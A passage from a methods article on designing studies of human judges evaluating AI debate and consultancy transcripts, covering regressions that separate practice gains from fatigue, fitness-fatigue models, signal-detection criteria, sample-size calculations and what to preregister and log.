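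One training study comes closer to separating practice gains from fatigue. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* (Jones, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), 43 mammogram readers interpreted 125 breast scans of a type that many of them had never read at work. The software shuffled the scans for each reader and revealed the true outcome after each one. Readers chose how many scans to read per session, and the statistical model had one term for scans read overall and another for scans read per session. Agreement with the true outcomes improved as readers worked through the set, and tended to be worse when they read more than 50 scans in one session.

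Random order removes the problem of suspicious cases coming first, and 125 scans are enough for a beginner to learn something. Some of the improvement may still have come from a shift in the readers' criterion for saying yes. Cancer was present in 55 of the 125 women, and readers knew only to expect more than usual, so they gradually learned from the feedback how often to say yes. Eighteen of the readers had also read the same scans about two years earlier, without learning the answers.

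The finding about long batches is weaker because the readers chose their own batch sizes. Someone who reads 60 scans in one go may be pressed for time or keen to finish the training, and would perhaps have read carelessly in a batch of 20 too. Jones and colleagues recommend batches of 50, but they would have had to assign the batch sizes to know whether stopping at 50 would help the people who went on for longer.

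## Regression with separate terms, and a debate study designed for it

The basic equation assumes that all judges learn and tire at the same rate and that the fortieth debate teaches as much as the first. A mixed-effects logistic regression drops both assumptions. It estimates the average for all judges together with how widely individual judges and questions vary around it. For a study that uses both debate and consultancy, the full equation is

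log-odds of a correct judgment = *skill* − *difficulty* + *b*·f(*E*) + *g*·*T* + *c*·(*s* − 1) + *D*·[*h* + *p*·f(*E*) + *q*·*T*]

As before, *E* is cumulative experience, *T* is time on task and *s* is the number of the current sitting. *D* is 1 for a debate and 0 for a consultancy. The values of *skill*, *b* and *g* differ between judges, and each question has its own *difficulty*. f(*E*) is a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, such as the natural logarithm of 1 + *E*.

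| Term | What it measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Practice gain in consultancy | Coaching; easier questions late in the study |
| *g* | Change per item since the last break, in consultancy | Judges who choose when to stop; breaks too short to clear fatigue |
| *c* | Everything else that changes between sittings | Sittings that all have the same length |
| *h* | Advantage of debate on a judge's first item | Running one protocol months before the other |
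| *p* | Extra practice gain in debate | New prompts or models in one protocol only |
| *q* | Extra change per item in debate | Items that take longer in one protocol |

Debate's advantage depends on the judge's experience, so *h* alone is not the average advantage. If *h* is 0.2, *p* is 0.01 and f(*E*) is *E*, the advantage is 0.2 for a newcomer and 0.6 for a judge who has already judged 40 items. A paper should therefore report the advantage at several levels of experience. Measuring a difference between slopes also takes many judgments. If half the items are debates, the standard error of *p* is about twice that of a single slope fitted to all the items, and halving it takes four times as many judgments.

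The difficulty terms correct some of the error introduced when judges quit. Because the Latin-square example has no noise, a regression with a term for each block recovers the true two-point gain exactly, even without the fourth judge. The regression can't correct the error if the judges who quit were the ones who tired fastest.

When judges meet one protocol long before the other, as they did in the New York study, the regression should split *E* into a count of earlier items in the same protocol and a count of earlier items in the other one. If both counts have the same coefficient, practice carries over fully between protocols. If the count for the other protocol has a coefficient near zero, judges are learning the specific format, and a judge who has done many debates is still a beginner at consultancies. The two coefficients can be separated only if some judges start with consultancies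 and others with debates.

### Curves and straight lines

With f(*E*) = ln(1 + *E*) and *b* = 0.2, the first debate adds 0.14 to a judge's log-odds and the 48th adds 0.004. Fitting a straight line to a curve like this understates fatigue. If judges with this practice curve work four sittings of 12 debates and lose 0.02 for every debate since their last break, a straight-line fit estimates *g* at about −0.016 instead of −0.02, because most of the learning happens in the first sitting, while time on task is also rising.

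A curve and a straight line are not collinear, so the software will now return separate estimates of *b* and *g* even from one unbroken sitting, but those estimates depend entirely on the assumption that learning levels off and fatigue doesn't. For example, a judge who merely warmed up over her first five debates would appear to have a practice gain. A team still needs to vary sitting lengths, and it should check whether its answer changes with a different curve.

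Fatigue may not follow a straight line either. In their 2024 typing model, Gupta and Rickard estimated that people slowed by about 30 milliseconds per sequence in trials of five sequences, but by only about 10 in trials of 15. They had not expected this, and suggest that people in the long trials kept up their speed by making more errors. Slowing that levels off during a trial would also produce a lower estimate for the long trials. A debate study that pools sittings of six and 24 should therefore let *g* differ between the two lengths, or let the fatigue term curve, before it reports one figure for everybody.

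### When judges change in different directions

*Time-Evolving Psychological Processes Over Repeated Decisions* (Gunawan, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed a 2008 experiment by Forstmann and colleagues in which 19 people each made 840 decisions about which way a cloud of dots was moving. Average accuracy fell from about 90% to just above 80%, a drop about as large as the effect the experiment was meant to study. Of three people whose records the paper plots, one got worse, one stayed level and one improved.

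An average slope hides this kind of variation. Suppose half the judges in a debate study gain 0.02 in log-odds per debate and the other half lose 0.02, so the average slope is zero. If all the judges began at 70% accuracy, after 40 debates half would be at 84% and half at 51%, but their average accuracy would have fallen only to 68%. A team that looked only at the average would keep its schedule, even though half of its judges should stop much sooner.

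Giving each judge her own slopes also avoids understating the uncertainty in the average slope. If practice slopes vary between judges with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average slope of 20 judges has a standard error of at least 0.0045, however many debates each judge decides. A regression with one slope for all judges would give a standard error below this as the number of debates grew.

Gunawan and colleagues compared four ways of describing change. All four use the same account of a simple decision, in which evidence for each answer accumulates until one side reaches a threshold. The static version keeps each person's parameters constant. The trend version makes them follow a straight line or a gentle bend over blocks of about 50 trials. The autoregressive version has no set direction:

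this block = average + *φ*·(previous block − average) + random change

A fourth version combines the trend with the autoregressive process. The autoregressive version fitted best by a wide margin, here and in two word-recognition experiments. For the moving dots, *φ* was 0.87, so half of any departure from the average remains after five blocks, or about 250 decisions.

According to the paper's text, the static version did worst in all three experiments, but in its table the trend version did slightly worse for the moving dots. This may be because the trend version gives everyone the same trend and treats a person's blocks as otherwise unrelated, so it cannot represent someone who is consistently better than the rest. The autoregressive version also pulls everyone towards a shared average, so its high *φ* probably reflects both lasting differences between people and slow drift. None of the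 four versions gave each person both a stable level and their own slope, so the comparison is not evidence against a regression that does.

None of these versions can separate learning from fatigue here either, because the 840 decisions came from a single session. Debate researchers can still learn from the paper that people have good and bad spells, which can look like trends. If a judge's log-odds vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two days has a standard deviation of 0.42. That is almost as large as the 0.48 she would gain from 24 debates at 0.02 each. A random term for each judge's sitting accounts for this variation, and without it the standard errors will be too small.

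Averaging over the whole session does not solve the problem. In about half the cases that Gunawan and colleagues illustrate for the dots experiment, the static estimate fell outside the range of the block-by-block estimates. In one of the word experiments, most people were still changing near the end of 1,920 trials.

### Gains that fade slowly and costs that fade quickly

The basic equation resets fatigue to zero at every break and never lets a judge forget. Sports scientists have a model with neither restriction. *The three-dimensional impulse-response model* credits Banister and Calvert with introducing the approach, in which each training session makes an athlete both fitter and more tired, and the tiredness fades sooner. Imbach, Sutton-Charani and colleagues (2022), in *The Use of Fitness-Fatigue Models for Sport Performance Modelling*, give the standard formula:

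performance on day *n* = *baseline* + *k*₁·Σ *w*(*i*)·e^(−(*n*−*i*)/*τ*₁) − *k*₂·Σ *w*(*i*)·e^(−(*n*−*i*)/*τ*₂)

Each sum runs over all earlier days *i*, and *w*(*i*) is the amount of work on that day. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set the size of the practice gain and the fatigue, and *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ set how many days each takes to fade.

For a judge, *w*(*i*) could be the number of debates and performance could be log-odds. Suppose she starts at 70%, decides 12 debates a day for four days, and has *k*₁ = 0.02, *k*₂ = 0.04, *τ*₁ = 40 days and *τ*₂ = 1 day. The formula gives 81% the next morning, 84% two days after that and 79% after 26 days away. She would still be partly fatigued in a test on the first morning, and some of what she had learned would have faded by a test a month later.

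The formula is hard to fit. If the two time constants are close, the two sums rise and fall together, and raising *k*₁ and *k*₂ by the same amount barely changes the prediction. Statisticians call such a problem ill-conditioned. *Training load responses modelling and model generalisation in elite sports* lists ill-conditioning among the reported faults of these models, along with instability, parameters that are hard to interpret and poor predictions. *From an indirect response pharmacodynamic model towards a secondary signal model* left two older versions out of its comparison because their results depended on the starting values of the time constants.

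Imbach and colleagues raise other objections to the model. It has a single input, so a short hard session and a long easy one can count as the same load, and the results are sensitive to how researchers measure that load. In the model, a session late in training adds as much as an identical one at the start. The formula leaves out sleep, diet and mood, although they may affect both how much an athlete trains and how well she performs. More elaborate versions do not reliably predict better.

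All of this applies to judges. A five-round debate is more work than a two-round one, and a judge who slept badly may judge fewer debates and judge them worse. A right-or-wrong verdict contains much less information than a race time. Gupta and Rickard had about 200 timed sequences from each person and still could not get their model to fit individuals consistently, so they fitted it to group averages. With 60 verdicts per judge, a debate team would do better to set the time constants in advance, try several plausible values and check whether its conclusion changes. It could then compare the result with the simpler regression.

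*Measuring and filtering reactive inhibition is essential for assessing serial decision making* (Török, Janacsek and colleagues, 2017) argues generally for removing this kind of slowing from learning scores. Any such correction depends on a model of how fatigue builds up. The corrected score understates learning if the model removes too little slowing, and overstates it if the model assumes more fatigue than occurred.

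Recent models of tired overseers make stronger assumptions. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides whether an AI classifier should handle each case or defer it to a human expert. The simulated expert's accuracy rises to a peak over the first few cases, then falls along an S-shaped curve as it handles more. In one example, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and then falls towards 50%. It returns to its starting level in the next session, so the early rise is a warm-up.

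Zhang and colleagues' system outperformed methods that treat the expert's accuracy as constant. This shows what such a system could gain if people tired in this way, but the fatigue curves come from general psychology, not from any expert's records. The mammogram readers described earlier declined far less steeply. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (Hod, 2026) presents a purely mathematical model in which errors only become more likely, with no learning or recovery.

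### Modelling what the judge accepts

In consultancy, a regression on accuracy can mistake a change in criterion for a practice gain. The remedy is to make acceptance the outcome and let the judge respond differently to honest and dishonest consultants. Let *A* be +½ when the consultant is arguing for the right answer and −½ when he is arguing for the wrong one. Then

z(chance that the judge accepts) = −*criterion* + *d′*·*A*

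*criterion* = *m*₀ + *m*₁·*E* + *m*₂·*T*

*d′* = *d*₀ + *d*₁·*E* + *d*₂·*T*

The coefficient *d*₁ is the practice gain in telling right from wrong, and *d*₂ is the change in that ability during a sitting. The coefficients *m*₁ and *m*₂ measure how much warier the judge becomes with experience and with time on task, respectively. The judge described earlier, who became warier but no more discerning, would have a *d*₁ near zero and a positive *m*₁.

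Each judge also needs her own criterion and *d′* in the model. Suppose two judges both have a *d′* of 2, but one accepts readily (criterion −1) and the other is suspicious (criterion +1). Together they accept 74% of the correct answers and 26% of the wrong ones, which gives a pooled *d′* of 1.28. If both move to a criterion of zero after a few weeks, the pooled *d′* rises to 2, though neither has become better at spotting a false argument. Judges' criteria could well converge in this way as they learn how often consultants lie.

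The same equations work for an AI assistant, with *A* showing whether its answer was right. Increasing deferral then appears as a falling criterion.

### Forty-eight debates and a rested test

A study designed for these models could work as follows. The researcher randomly assigns judges to two sittings of 24 debates, four sittings of 12 or eight sittings of six, with one sitting a day. Judges read transcripts that one version of the AI model produced in advance, so the debaters can't change during the study. For each judge, software picks 48 questions, each about a different story, and shuffles them. The groups with fewer sittings start later, so that everyone finishes on the same date. Everyone then rests for the same length of time and judges 12 new debates in one sitting, without feedback.

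The table shows expected accuracy at the start of that test for judges who began at 70%. The three columns use the assumptions and rates from the earlier examples.

| Schedule | Fatigue only hides learning | Fatigue also slows learning | Only breaks help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sittings of 24 | 86% | 82% | 78% |
| 4 sittings of 12 | 86% | 84% | 84% |
| 8 sittings of 6 | 86% | 85% | 92% |

If only breaks help, the first two groups differ by six points, 78% against 84%. For two accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the number of independent judgments each group needs, at a 5% significance level and 80% power, is

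7.85·[*a*₁(1 − *a*₁) + *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)] / (*a*₁ − *a*₂)² = 7.85 × (0.1716 + 0.1344) / 0.0036 ≈ 667

Twelve judgments by one person are not independent, because a good judge tends to get most of them right. If any two of her judgments correlate at 0.05, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55, to about 1,034 per group, or 87 judges after rounding up. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a variance between judges of about 0.3 in log-odds, which is what Michael and colleagues estimated for human consultancy. If the correlation were 0.10, each group would need 117 judges.

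Three groups of 87 make 261 judges, who would make 15,660 judgments, including practice. That is roughly two and a half times as many as Khan and colleagues collected in all ten of their experiments, and at nine minutes each it would take about 2,350 hours. Groups of 87 are enough if the study names one main comparison in advance, but testing all three pairs of groups, with the usual correction for multiple comparisons, would require 115 judges per group.

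Other questions cost far less or far more:

| Comparison on the 12-debate test | Independent judgments per group | Judges per group |
|---|---|---|
| No practice (70%) against 48 debates (86%) | 103 | 14 |
| 78% against 84% | 667 | 87 |
| 2 sittings against 8, if fatigue slows learning (82% against 85%) | about 2,480 | 320 |

Most readers will first want to know whether practice helps at all. If the gain is this large, adding a fourth group of 15 or 20 people who take only the test would be enough to find out. Finding out whether long sittings harm learning is much harder, and even a study with 261 judges would probably fail to detect a three-point loss. Small gaps during practice also require large samples. Measuring the four-point gap in the earlier example of an afternoon's work would take about 2,400 independent judgments per group, or some 880 judges per group if each contributes her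 last three debates.

The regression makes better use of the same data because it draws on all 48 practice debates and compares judges with themselves. With 261 judges, the standard errors would be about 0.004 for *b* and 0.006 for *g*, even with the term for breaks in the model, so true values of 0.02 and −0.02 would be easy to detect. These figures assume straight-line effects and full recovery overnight, while the comparison on the rested test doesn't assume a particular shape for either effect. A team should run both analyses and be suspicious if the results conflict.

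The questions also need undisputed answers, because even a perfect judge could have scored only about 92% in the New York study, and the eight-sitting group could reach that score.

### What twenty judges can show

The long-running debate studies had 19 and 21 judges. Twenty judges in two groups of ten would make 120 judgments per group on the final test. That is enough to detect a gap of about 19 points, such as 65% against 84%, which is larger than any plausible effect of a schedule.

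Comparing each judge's accuracy at the start of early and late sittings, when the judge is rested, is more promising. Suppose 20 judges each complete 12 sittings of six debates, for a total of 216 hours of judging. The researcher compares the first three debates of each sitting across the first four and last four sittings. This gives 240 early judgments and 240 late ones by the same people, with little fatigue in either set. The study could reliably detect a gain of about ten percentage points or more. If practice adds 0.02 per debate, accuracy would rise from 74% to 88%, so the study would very probably detect the gain.

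The weakness of this design is that the effects of anything else that changes over those weeks can be mistaken for practice gains. Random question order and fixed transcripts remove two of the main alternative explanations. Starting half the judges a few weeks later helps with the rest, because new and experienced judges then work on the same dates. With ten judges in each group, this is only a rough check, but it would reveal a large change in the software or the instructions.

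The researcher could also split twenty judges among the three schedules, six or seven to each, for 48 debates. If the researcher assumes that breaks have no effect of their own, the standard error of *b* is about 0.006, small enough to detect a gain of 0.02. Without that assumption, it is about 0.013, too large to detect that gain. The standard error of *g* is about 0.02 either way, so a study of this size could detect a practice gain without showing whether the judges had tired.

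### What to preregister and log

Simulating the study before running it shows whether its schedule can separate practice gains from fatigue. Gunawan and colleagues generated artificial data from each of their four models, with 2,000 decisions and their response times per person. They confirmed that their method identified the right model each time, including when nothing had changed over time. A team planning a debate study should do the same with its own numbers of judges and debates, and check whether the regression recovers the values of *b*, *g* and *c* used in the simulation.

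In a study of whether practice helps, excluding people who do not improve would make practice seem to help even if it did not. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) used such a rule, dropping participants whose reaction times did not fall significantly during training as distracted or not learning. Together with limits on speed and accuracy, this removed 29 of 135 people. If nobody was learning, about one person in 40 would pass the rule by chance, and everyone left in the data would seem to be improving. The paper also chose which slopes could vary between people by which model fitted best. It is safer to decide this in advance when the slopes themselves are being studied.

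Before the first judgment, a team should preregister:

- the main comparison, its date and the smallest difference that would change how the team schedules its judges;
- the full regression, including the practice curve, the slopes that vary between judges and any assumption about *c*;
- the length of gap that counts as a break, with two or three alternatives to try;
- the rules for excluding people and judgments, none of which may depend on whether performance rose or fell;
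- how the analysis will treat judges who quit, and whether they will still be invited to the final test.

For every judgment, the software should then record:

- when the judge opened the debate, took each turn and gave her verdict, along with any long idle period in between;
- the planned and actual length of the gap since her last sitting, and whether she slept or did other work in it;
- her verdict and stated confidence, the correct answer, and which side or consultant was arguing for it;
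- the question's position in the sitting and in the study, and how many items she had completed in each protocol;
- any feedback or coaching she had received, with its date;
- the versions of the AI model, prompts, instructions and interface;
- whether the judgment was later excluded, under which rule, and who made the decision.
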